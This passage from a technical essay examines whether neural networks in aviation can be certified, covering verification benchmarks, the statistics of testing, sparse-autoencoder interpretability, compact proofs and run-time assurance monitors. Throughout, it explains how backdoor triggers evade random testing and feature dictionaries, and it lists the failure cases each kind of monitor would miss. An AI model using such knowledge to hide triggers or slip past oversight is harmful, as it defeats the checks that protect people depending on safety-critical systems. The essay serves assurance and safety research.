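A benchmark in the 2025 competition turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(r − p − q) gives 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. Inputs between 0 and 1 could make every clause neuron 0 without solving the puzzle, so the network also computes p − ReLU(2p − 1), which is zero only when p is exactly 0 or 1. A puzzle with 100 variables and 500 clauses needs 700 hidden neurons. A verifier that could quickly check every network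 of this kind could quickly solve every such puzzle. However, NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and three of the competing tools solved all 100 puzzles in the benchmark.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) puts the practical limit of formal verification at a few thousand neurons. The competition's results exceed that limit. The table shows the winning tool's results on some of the benchmarks. Each question covers one network, one region and one property, and the tool had roughly 100 seconds per question on collision avoidance, transformers and residual networks.

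| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 | 100% |
| Small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% |
| Residual networks, 100 image classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |
| Residual network, 200 image classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% |
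| VGG16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 100% |

Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. The transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are among the smallest in the table but were the hardest to verify, even though their designers had cut them to two or three layers. The largest network has a perfect score partly because some of its questions let only one pixel vary. The figures for the transformers and residual networks understate what the tools can do, because the team that built the winning tool proposed these benchmarks and had removed images that a basic method could already verify.

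A proof is only as reliable as the program that produces it. One benchmark consists of 50 questions, each with a hidden counterexample, so any claimed proof points to a bug in the verifier. Two tools claimed proofs, one for 12 of the questions and the other for 18. Kaulen and colleagues also report counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the hardware rounded numbers differently. A property proved for a network on a developer's machine may therefore be violated by a small margin on the aircraft's computer.

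### Stating a property about images

For an image, the user has to describe the region in pixels, and few conditions that matter to an engineer are simple to describe that way. The usual region is a box around one photograph. In the transformer benchmark, each of the 3,072 colour values may change by at most one step on a scale of 255. A proof then shows that faint noise cannot change the answer for that photograph. It does not cover the yellow square, which changes a few pixels by much more than one step. A runway network that relies on grass would pass, because the grass looks the same throughout the box.

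Another benchmark uses camera movement, which is closer to what an engineer cares about. It gives the verifier the calculated lowest and highest values of each pixel as the camera moves. The movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards.

A third approach uses a generator, a network that turns a few numbers into an image. One benchmark joins a generator to a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. The joined network has four inputs: the distance from the centreline, the heading error, and two numbers that stand for variation in the surroundings. A user can specify the region in metres and degrees. The leading tools settled all 60 of the benchmark's questions. But a proof covers only the images the generator can produce. If the generator learned from pictures without the afternoon shadow that confused TaxiNet, the proof gives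 no evidence of how the controller handles that shadow.

The competition's language benchmark has a similar gap. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a small network then classifies. The region is the smallest box in a 30-dimensional space that contains several rewordings of one sentence. The proof covers the small classifier but not the language model that produced its inputs. The box may also contain points that correspond to no sentence, so some counterexamples may be harmless.

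### What failure-free tests establish

Testing needs only a supply of inputs, so it avoids the problem of describing a region. If a system fails each test with probability p and the tests are independent, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5 per cent. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/n. If a runway detector passes tests on 400 pairs of images, its failure rate on such pairs is probably below 0.75 per cent. With 10,000 pairs, the bound would be 0.03 per cent.

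The limit in aviation is far stricter, at one catastrophic failure per billion hours for functions such as flight control. Showing by testing that software meets this limit would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need about 342 years, and any failure would mean repairing the software and starting again.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli concluded from calculations of this kind that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix faults, do not remove the need for excessive testing.

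A Bayesian calculation gives a similar result. If someone starts with no preference among possible failure rates and then sees t hours without a failure, the probability of another h hours without one is t/(t + h). After 10,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 10,000 is one half. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concludes that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified.

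These limits also apply to hand-written software. Aviation regulators accept such software because the evidence for it includes tracing and coverage analysis as well as tests, but tracing and coverage analysis fail for trained networks.

By the same arithmetic, random testing can easily miss a hidden trigger. If a random test contains the trigger with probability one in a million, 100,000 tests all miss it with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 0.90. It would take about three million tests to have a 95 per cent chance of including the trigger at least once. If each test represents an hour of flight, this fault is a thousand times more frequent than the aviation target allows, yet 100,000 hours of testing will usually not reveal it.

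An attacker can make an unintended function much harder to find by random testing. If the trigger is a sequence of three particular words from a vocabulary of 50,000, three words drawn at random match it about once in 10¹⁴ tries. In operation the attacker types those words deliberately, so the failure rate under test does not predict the failure rate in use. The 3/n bound holds only for inputs drawn from the same source as the tests.

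### A proposed statistical certificate

Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, propose a certificate that would give regulators an estimate of a system's failure rate. A public authority sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and a set of disturbances, ε, that the system must tolerate. The developer then estimates the failure rate by sampling, without using the network's weights.

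The estimate uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA generates many perturbed copies of one input and records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer on each copy. If these values follow a normal distribution, possibly after a transformation, RoMA fits that distribution and calculates the probability that the network's confidence in a wrong answer exceeds a chosen threshold. gRoMA repeats this for many inputs in a category, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

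RoMA fits a curve to its sample, which lets it estimate the probability of a failure that never occurred in that sample. On small collision-avoidance networks, its estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1 per cent and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. For a failure rate of one in a billion, however, the estimate depends on the shape of the curve six standard deviations from its centre. A sample of 1,000 copies usually reaches only a little beyond three, so a normality test doesn't check the part of the curve that determines the estimate. In experiments with misspelled text, the values often failed the normality test. The estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth, but an error of that size is more than a million times larger than one in a billion.

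The margin for sampling error is a further obstacle. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, under which the average of n independent values between 0 and 1 is below the true mean by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). For 99 per cent confidence and a margin of one in a billion, n must be about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which would take about 73,000 years at a million images per second. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative. They have not certified a real system, and they present their example, an emergency braking system for cars, as a proof of concept.

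Their example also takes δ from aviation as a rate per hour of operation, but compares it with a failure rate per disturbed image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so comparing the two rates requires a model of how errors on single images lead to a failure to brake.

The certificate also depends on the disturbances resembling those in operation. Levy and Perl state that it no longer holds if conditions move outside ε, and that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so certify an unsafe system. They exclude deliberate attacks from its scope. In the braking example, the disturbances are glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise, and the procedure starts only from images that the network classifies correctly. If a runway network relied on the grass, the procedure would exclude the images on which the grass misled it. In the remaining images,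 moderate glare or noise would leave the grass visible and the network's answer unchanged.

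## Reading a network's internals in place of its code

If an engineer could read the runway network the way they read the horn program, they might see directly that it relies on the grass. Mechanistic interpretability tries to make such reading possible. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the field's aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode.

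Safety researchers would like to establish claims such as "a model will never lie", which cover every input and not just typical ones. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, suggested that a complete list of a network's features might make such claims possible. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the presence of grass. Reviewers would go through the list and check that nothing on it is unwanted, a strategy that researchers call enumerative safety. Olah himself described the idea as vague and highly speculative. As an argument, it runs:

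1. The list contains every feature that the network computes.
2. The label on each feature correctly describes what the feature responds to.
3. The listed features account for the network's behaviour.
4. Checking the features one at a time also covers their combinations.
5. No feature on the list is unwanted.
6. Therefore the network has no unintended function.

### More features than neurons

Neurons often don't each represent one feature, so listing a network's neurons doesn't necessarily list its features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed why in small networks. When features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely present, a network can store more of them than it has neurons. This is called superposition.

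Suppose a layer of the runway network passes on only two numbers, which may be negative, and has to represent three features. It can give each feature its own direction:

| Feature | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Painted markings | 1 | 0 |
| Grass | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Shadow | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If only grass is present, the layer passes on (−0.5, 0.87). To read a feature, the next layer multiplies these two numbers by the feature's row and adds the results. This gives 1 for grass and −0.5 for each of the others, and a ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, so the reading is perfect. If grass and markings are both present, the layer passes on (0.5, 0.87), and grass and markings each read 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features are present, the numbers cancel to (0, 0), the same as for an empty scene. The network can tolerate such errors when the features seldom occur together.

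In a network with superposition, features correspond to directions across several neurons. A single neuron's activation has no meaning of its own, so a reviewer who inspects neurons one by one will not find the features. Elhage and colleagues thought developers could train models without superposition, but expected a large loss of performance. If a model does have superposition, researchers have to find these directions after training.

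### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that searches for these directions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a language model with a single layer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on many inputs and record the numbers x that one layer passes on each time. These are the layer's activations.
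2. Train an encoder to turn x into a much longer list of strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on, most of which are zero.
3. Train a decoder to rebuild x as x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, usually plus a constant, where each d is a direction. The directions form the dictionary. Training minimises the squared size of x − x̂ and limits how many strengths are non-zero, either by a penalty or by keeping only the k largest.
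4. Look at the inputs on which each strength is high, and write a label for it. A language model often does this step.

Suppose an autoencoder has learned the three directions in the table, and the layer passes on (−0.40, 0.90) for some image. The encoder computes −0.40 for markings, 0.98 for grass and −0.58 for shadow, and sets the negative values to zero. The decoder multiplies the grass direction by 0.98 and returns (−0.49, 0.85), leaving an error of (0.09, 0.05). The squared length of the error is about 1 per cent of the original's, so the single label "grass" seems to explain 99 per cent of what the layer passed on.

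The 1 per cent that the dictionary leaves out may be noise, or it may be a fourth feature, such as the yellow square that triggers the backdoor, stored along (0.87, 0.5) with a strength of 0.1. A neuron in the next layer might have weights 87 and 50. Grass adds nothing to its output, because −0.5 × 87 and 0.87 × 50 cancel. The neuron would then pass on about 10 from the true activation and zero from the reconstruction, so the part left out would decide the network's answer.

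### Completeness of the list

Enumerating a network's features requires that the network have one true set of them and that the autoencoder find it. Lewis Smith argues in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* that the strategy relies on strong assumptions of this kind, and that these are probably untrue even if weaker versions hold.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. They matched features between pairs of autoencoders and counted a feature as shared if the match had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions have a similarity of 1, perpendicular ones 0). For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, only 30 per cent were shared. On a much smaller model, they trained nine autoencoders with 32,000 features each,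 and about 35 per cent of the features in one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its nearest counterpart in another run responded to something unrelated.

Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not an exhaustive list of features. If a network had a fixed set of features and each run drew from it at random, a 30 per cent overlap between two lists would imply a set about 3.3 times as long as either list. If there is no fixed set, it is unclear what a complete list would be.

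*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and make the model's predictions. Pooling features from several runs produced a more stable dictionary. The unstable features have little individual effect and respond mostly to rare surface patterns in the text. These results are somewhat reassuring about ordinary performance, but less so for a certifier, because a backdoor's trigger can also be a rare surface pattern.

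An autoencoder also learns only from the activations in its training data. If no image contains the yellow square, training does not push the dictionary to include a feature for it. The coverage report for the horn program at least marked line 7 as untested, but a dictionary does not show which features are missing.

Accurate reconstruction also does not show that an autoencoder has found all the true features. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known, some of which occurred only together with others. In 200 runs, reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no run recovered all the features. The learned direction closest to a true feature typically had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 with it (roughly 45 to 60 degrees apart), while the criterion for recovery was 0.95 (18 degrees).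 These runs covered only ten of 165 planned settings, so other settings may do better.

### Labels

Paulo and Belrose also tested the explanations that a language model wrote to label each feature. They scored how well each explanation separated 100 passages that activated the feature from 100 that did not. Guessing would score about 0.5. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the explanations scored below 0.62. A reviewer who relies on such explanations will often be wrong about when a feature is active.

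A label can also score well and still be wrong. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct activations cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together. If the training images come from an airport where grass borders every runway and no taxiway, the autoencoder may therefore learn one direction for "runway with grass". A reviewer would probably label it "runway" and approve it, and the label would pass every check on images from that airport. The correlation that produced the shortcut would also have produced the wrong label.

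In a related example from Olah, a layer that detects snouts, fur and eyes contains enough information to predict whether a dog is present. A researcher who searches that layer for a dog detector will therefore find one, even if the network doesn't combine the parts until a later layer.

Some features may not be single directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that networks arrange some concepts along curved surfaces, which an autoencoder covers with many features that each capture a small piece. Different runs may divide the same surface differently, which would explain part of the instability across seeds. A reviewer who labels these features one by one may find no meaning in them or assign a wrong one. Labeling whole groups of features would address this, but it requires a way to find the groups.

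### Unexplained error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error left when sparse autoencoders reconstruct the activations of three language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. A linear function of the activation explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary, which suggests that autoencoders fail to learn large groups of directions.

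Enlarging the dictionary reduced the predictable part of the error. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude with the number of active features held fixed. Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each part separately. The one for the unpredictable part left about 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the predictable part, and its features were harder to interpret. The unpredictable part therefore seems to contain fewer undiscovered features. A more powerful method of choosing feature strengths reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged.

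Engels and colleagues also found that replacing a model's activations with reconstructions made its predictions worse, and that both parts of the error contributed roughly in proportion to their size.

Later results also vary by layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) applied a crosscoder, an autoencoder that uses one dictionary of features for many layers, to a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. The crosscoder's reconstruction preserved more than 90 per cent of the first layer's contribution to performance but only 13 per cent of the last layer's. A reviewer who approved every feature in that dictionary would therefore have reviewed little of what the last layer does.

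### Combinations of features

A dictionary of 131,000 features has about 8.6 billion pairs, and a reviewer who took one second per pair would need about 270 years. Reviewers cannot skip the pairs, because several features usually contribute to each neuron at once. *Interactions between crosscoder features* found that a neuron's largest contributor supplied about 30 per cent of its input on average. Keeping only that contributor for each neuron and input left the model with 10 per cent of the performance that the full dictionary preserved.

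They then trained crosscoders with a penalty on the other contributors. At one penalty setting, the largest contributor retained 63 per cent of the performance, so the penalty reduced the number of combinations that matter but did not eliminate them. Early results in the same study also suggest that features interact significantly in models with planted backdoors.

The premise that no feature is unwanted is also hard to support because features combine. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model which represents the world will also represent deception, so it would be better to claim that deception features play no part in certain computations than that they are absent. Similarly, a feature for grass may help the runway network find the runway's edge in fog, but the same feature is a shortcut when it overrides the painted markings. The reviewer therefore has to judge how the network uses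 each feature, which requires knowing how features combine.

### A vision-based landing system

Engineers may get useful evidence from a partial account of a network's internals. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) consider a full account of a modern network out of reach and instead test a necessary condition for approval. The network should separate the content of a scene, such as runway edges, from its style, such as haze or colour, and base its answers mostly on content.

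Their network locates four corner points of a runway in an image taken during the approach. A vision transformer divides the image into 256 patches and produces 384 numbers for each. A final step with only about 1,500 weights scores the patches and averages their positions to give the corners. This step is too small to contain much hidden computation, so the engineers concentrated on the patch numbers. The median error on test images from the LARD 2.0 data set was 1.9 pixels.

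Valentin and colleagues decomposed the patch numbers with K-SVD, an older algorithm for learning dictionaries. Their dictionary had 512 directions. Using eight per patch, it explained more than 90 per cent of the variance on a sample weighted towards the patches that the final step relied on most. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that classical dictionary learning, unlike sparse autoencoders, often recovers the same dictionary each time.

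The images come from a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two satellite image services. A direction that is active about equally often in all four sources counts as content, and one that is active mostly in one or two counts as style. The engineers measure this by dividing the standard deviation of the four activation rates by their mean. Rates of 9, 10, 10 and 11 per cent give 0.07, while rates of 20, 0, 0 and 0 per cent give 1.7. The engineers split the directions at the median, so half of them count as content whatever the rates are.

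The researchers estimated how much the final step relies on each direction by multiplying the weight it gives to the direction by the direction's average strength. Content directions accounted for 82 per cent of the total, with a standard deviation of about 5 points over five training runs. The image patches that most strongly activated a selection of these directions showed threshold markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines. A less accurate network, trained from scratch, scored 80 per cent with a median error of 3.2 pixels, so the measure did not distinguish between the two networks.

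The test for content would probably not catch the grass shortcut, because grass borders runways in both the simulator and satellite images. A grass direction could therefore be active equally often in all four sources and count as content. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem, with clear skies as their example. They did not remove individual directions to see how the answers change or check that the results hold when the network is retrained, and they leave both to later work.

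The study is meant to help meet guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which asks that such systems build and monitor their own "situation representation". Valentin and colleagues interpret this as the internal features that connect a network's input to its output. They therefore trained a simple classifier to judge from the active directions whether an image contains what the network needs. Using 34 of the 512 directions, of which 78 per cent were content, it reached an AUC of 0.96. The negative examples were crops with all four runway corners outside the picture, so this result shows that the classifier can recognise a missing runway, but not that it would detect a network relying on the wrong thing.

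### Compact proofs

Unlike these studies, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) bounds how much the unexplained parts of a model could affect its behavior. It does this by converting an explanation into a proof. Running a model on every input in a finite set proves its accuracy on that set, but someone who understands the mechanism should be able to prove a similar result with less computation. The proof assumes the worst about every part of the network that the explanation does not cover. If the explanation is wrong, the proof remains valid but its guarantee is weaker.

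Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, a task with 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Each model had one layer and about 8,300 weights. They found that the models give each number a share of attention that grows about 3.4 times with every step up in value, and then copy the number that gets the most attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters. So a model that is right on certain simplified inputs, with at most three different numbers, is right on all the inputs they represent.

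| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average over the models) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only the simplified inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also approximate parts of the mechanism | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding errors | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The proof from simplified inputs needs about four million times less computation than running every input, and it loses less than 5 percentage points. Reducing the computation further weakens the guarantee quickly, because small errors multiply. In one part of the model, a single pattern was about 620 times larger than the next, so ignoring the rest did little harm in practice. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices that produce this part and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.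 They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not build up.

These guarantees concern average accuracy, so they do little to rule out hidden behaviour. A guarantee of 95.3 per cent leaves about 787,000 inputs on which the model may do anything, and a backdoor on a single input would lower the accuracy by one part in 16.8 million. The method can in principle use any formally defined measure of performance, but using it to exclude unintended functions would again require a complete specification.

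Compact proofs are better at exposing an inadequate explanation than the usual scoring of feature labels, which doesn't test whether an explanation leads to a useful guarantee. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Two earlier teams had published different explanations of such networks, and neither led to a useful guarantee. A proof based on a new explanation that unified the two guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the trained networks, and it ran three times faster than checking every input.

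Attempts to reach larger models have had to accept narrower guarantees. *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how a crosscoder could supply the explanation for a proof automatically, but the error terms are too large to guarantee anything about a whole model, and a useful bound was possible only for individual layers. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used neural network verifiers to find the parts of vision models responsible for a behaviour, with guarantees that hold over continuous regions of inputs.

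*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reached the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by changing the model. The researchers replaced one mechanism, which handles quotation marks, with a short symbolic program and adjusted the rest of the model so that it could not bypass the program. They proved that the resulting circuit of three connections behaves as the program specifies on 1,280 fixed prompts. The proof does not apply to the original GPT-2. A manufacturer could install the altered model instead, but the proof would still cover only that one mechanism on those 1,280 prompts.

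## Limiting the harm of unintended behaviour with run-time monitors

A proof about three connections in GPT-2 covers far less than a proof about a camera network that steers an aircraft would have to. Manufacturers who want to use such a network can instead design the rest of the aircraft so that a wrong output does no damage, an approach engineers call run-time assurance. A run-time monitor, which they verify separately, tracks the system in operation and switches to a safe alternative when the system approaches danger.

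### A different claim

Cofer proposes run-time assurance for learned components because tracing, coverage analysis and, so far, formal methods cannot rule out unintended behaviour in them. The network "may still contain surprises", but the architecture around it keeps them from affecting the aircraft's safety. Cofer equates this with having no unintended functionality, although it is a weaker claim, closer to Innocuity than to the aim of DO-178C, because unintended functions may still be present.

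With a run-time monitor, the developer has to show that the monitor detects every dangerous situation early enough, that the switch to the fallback works, and that the fallback is safe from every state in which it may take over. None of this requires knowing what the network computes.

Run-time monitoring is older than learned components. Crashes into the ground have been the leading cause of deaths in F-16 fighters (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026), and an automatic system now guards against them. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain and, if the two meet, rolls the wings level and pulls up. The system supervises a human pilot, whose behaviour, like a trained model's, cannot be traced to requirements.

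### How the parts work together

In Cofer's example, a network estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline, and the steering follows that estimate. Monitors use other data to check whether the aircraft is still safely on the tarmac. If not, a switch overrides the normal commands, and a simple, verified program brakes the aircraft to a stop.

The switch must act early enough for braking to keep the aircraft on the tarmac. Suppose the edge of the tarmac is 8 metres from the centreline, and the aircraft taxis at 10 metres per second with its heading 6 degrees off. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs v²/2a = 25 metres to stop and drifts about 2.6 metres sideways. If the monitor's position estimate can be off by 2 metres, braking must start when the estimate is 8 − 2.6 − 2 = 3.4 metres from the centreline. At 5 metres per second, the aircraft stops within 6.25 metres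 and drifts about 0.65 metres, so braking can wait until the estimate is 5.3 metres from the centreline.

Singletary and colleagues give the general form. Let h(x) be a number that is zero or more whenever the state x respects the limits, such as 8 metres minus the distance from the centreline. Let φ(θ, x) be the state that the aircraft reaches θ seconds after the fallback takes over in state x. A state is safe to operate in if

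- h(φ(θ, x)) ≥ 0 for every θ from 0 to some horizon T, and
- by time T the aircraft has reached a smaller set of states in which the fallback can keep it indefinitely, such as standing still on the tarmac.

The aircraft stays safe if the system hands control to the fallback while the aircraft is still in a state from which the fallback can keep it within its limits. This holds whatever the network commanded beforehand, even if the network has a backdoor, but it depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft moves.

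ASTM International has an industry standard for this arrangement, F3269. The 2017 edition describes how to bound the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain "complex functions", which Cofer takes to include learned components. One goal was to make the standard detailed enough for the FAA to accept monitors built to it. A manufacturer could then keep changing the complex function, for example by retraining a network, without recertifying the aircraft each time. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, apply similar reasoning to the US military's airworthiness criteria, under which they consider neural control systems difficult or impossible to certify.

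### What a monitor can observe

Cofer distinguishes four kinds of monitor by what they observe. The table applies them to the taxiing network and adds an example of what each could miss.

| Observed | Check | Possible miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Does the image come from conditions in which the network does badly? | A yellow square in an otherwise ordinary image |
| Internal state | Does the activation pattern go with errors or low confidence? | A shortcut that operates on every image |
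| Outputs | Is the estimate out of bounds or inconsistent? | A wrong but plausible estimate |
| System state | Is the aircraft still on the runway? | A harm that no monitored limit describes |

Input monitors often look for data unlike the training data. *Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems* argues that such detectors are poorly suited to situations that never came up in development if the system's underlying dynamics change but its data still look normal.

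Monitoring a network's outputs requires a rule that separates acceptable estimates from dangerous ones. Pasareanu (2024), in *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, derives such rules by replacing the network with a simpler model of its possible behaviour and working out which outputs would keep the whole system safe. The resulting rule serves as the monitor.

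A monitor on the system state has the advantage of responding to an error regardless of its cause. It responds in the same way to an aircraft that drifts because of grass, a yellow square or the combination of 4 pm and desert, even if nobody anticipated these causes. But it enforces only the limits that someone wrote down. For example, a monitor that only checks whether an aircraft is within 8 metres of a centreline won't respond if the aircraft follows the centreline of the wrong taxiway.

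### The taxiing demonstration

Cofer's team built this architecture around Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. Collins Aerospace worked on it with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota as part of a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The monitored system had to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway and avoid stopping on the runway unnecessarily.

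Three of the monitors estimate the distance from the centreline with conventional algorithms. The preferred one adds up the velocities reported by GPS. A computer-vision monitor, which looks for the painted line by detecting edges and patterns, takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate. Its estimate also resets the GPS position. An inertial monitor, which adds up measured accelerations, is the last resort and starts from the best estimate of the other two.

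The inertial monitor comes last because its errors accumulate. A constant error of 0.02 metres per second squared in the measured acceleration causes a position error of ½ × 0.02 × t² metres, which is 1 metre after 10 seconds and 4 metres after 20.

A selector continually picks the monitor with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then issues one of three commands (normal, slow or halt) based on the aircraft's current position and where it would come to rest. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that they are correct. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data, and its result helps determine when the aircraft may resume after a slow or halt command.

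The engineers deliberately made the network unreliable by training it only on morning images and running it at 4 pm. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. They also kept it safe when the engineers trained the network only on afternoon images and ran it at noon, this time by issuing slow and halt commands based on the predicted distance from the centreline. These runs demonstrate that the architecture can contain a badly trained network, but a few runs with deliberate defects do not establish how often the monitors themselves would fail. The task also suits the method unusually well, because GPS can check the camera and the aircraft can stop.

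### Flight tests

Because an aircraft in flight cannot stop, Cofer's design for collision avoidance places a baseline avoidance function beside the network, with a monitor and a contingency manager. Cofer later described a flight demonstration that used run-time assurance to "guarantee" the absence of unintended behaviours in a neural collision-avoidance system.

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes a Boeing network of this kind that flew on a Cessna 208, a single-engine turboprop, in Washington State in 2021. It had learned from about a million encounters in a simplified two-dimensional simulation. The network's decisions produce a route of 20 waypoints, 20 seconds apart, which the aircraft's existing controller follows. Because the network doesn't move the control surfaces itself, another program or a person can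 check the route before the aircraft flies it.

In more than 10,000 random simulated encounters, the network avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98 per cent of the time. Osipychev and colleagues consider the 2 per cent failure rate too high for the system to operate alone and say it needs a safety layer. The monitor they describe tracks how far the aircraft departs from its predicted movement. It can request a new route or reject the network's plan and switch to a backup mode.

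In most of the failures, the aircraft started so close together that probably no fallback could have prevented the conflict. A guarantee can therefore cover only encounters that begin while the fallback can still prevent a conflict. Each simulated encounter also involved only one other aircraft, which never reacted and whose position and speed were perfectly known.

Singletary and colleagues tested a smoother kind of intervention on a modified F-16. Their system mixes the pilot's command with the fallback's, using a weight λ that ranges from 0, where the pilot's command passes unchanged, to 1, where the fallback has full control. In 14 scenarios over five flights, the pilot deliberately tried to exceed limits on g-force, altitude and position, and the aircraft stayed within all of them. These flights had a human pilot, but the safety argument does not depend on where the commands come from,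 so it should carry over to a network, although a network might issue sequences of commands that no pilot would try.

Engineers planning flight tests of a neural network use other safeguards alongside the monitor. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of a hypothetical flight in which a network rejoins a formation. Run-time assurance would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a geofence, while a human safety pilot would be ready to take over at any moment. Separate tests would use a scripted controller in place of the network. Ancel (2024) describes safety functions for unmanned aircraft that run independently of the unassured autopilot and take emergency action automatically or through the pilot.

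### A network with a table of its own errors

For some tasks, engineers can list all of a network's errors in advance. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) call a network combined with such a list a "safety net". They applied safety nets to two simplified collision-avoidance systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. Both start from a lookup table that holds the correct advice for every point on a grid of situations.

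The engineers train a network on the whole grid, run it at every point, and store each point where it is wrong in an error table, along with the correct advice. In operation, the program checks the table first and uses the network only if the current situation isn't there. The combined system agrees with the original advice at every grid point, however poor the network is, though a worse network needs a longer table.

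| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points, all parts together | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the network gets right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Error table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Correct advice for every point, at one byte each | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare their results with the 4 GiB or more that a table alone would need for ACAS X, the full collision-avoidance system. The last row, calculated from the number of grid points, shows that for these reduced systems a plain list of the correct advice would take less memory than the safety net and would need no network. Christensen and colleagues estimate that tighter encoding would shrink the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB. Compression could matter more for the full systems, which have up to 1.2 billion points in each part, but nobody knows yet how large a safety net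 for them would be.

The approach applies only where a finite table already gives the right answer for every situation. It cannot be used on images from a runway camera, for example, because there are too many possible images to list and no table of correct answers. The guarantee holds only at the grid points. HCAS has a point for every 9 degrees of bearing, and a real situation between points receives the advice for the nearest one. An earlier version of the method proved agreement over whole regions between grid points, and extending the new version to do the same is future work.

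### Conditions for the argument

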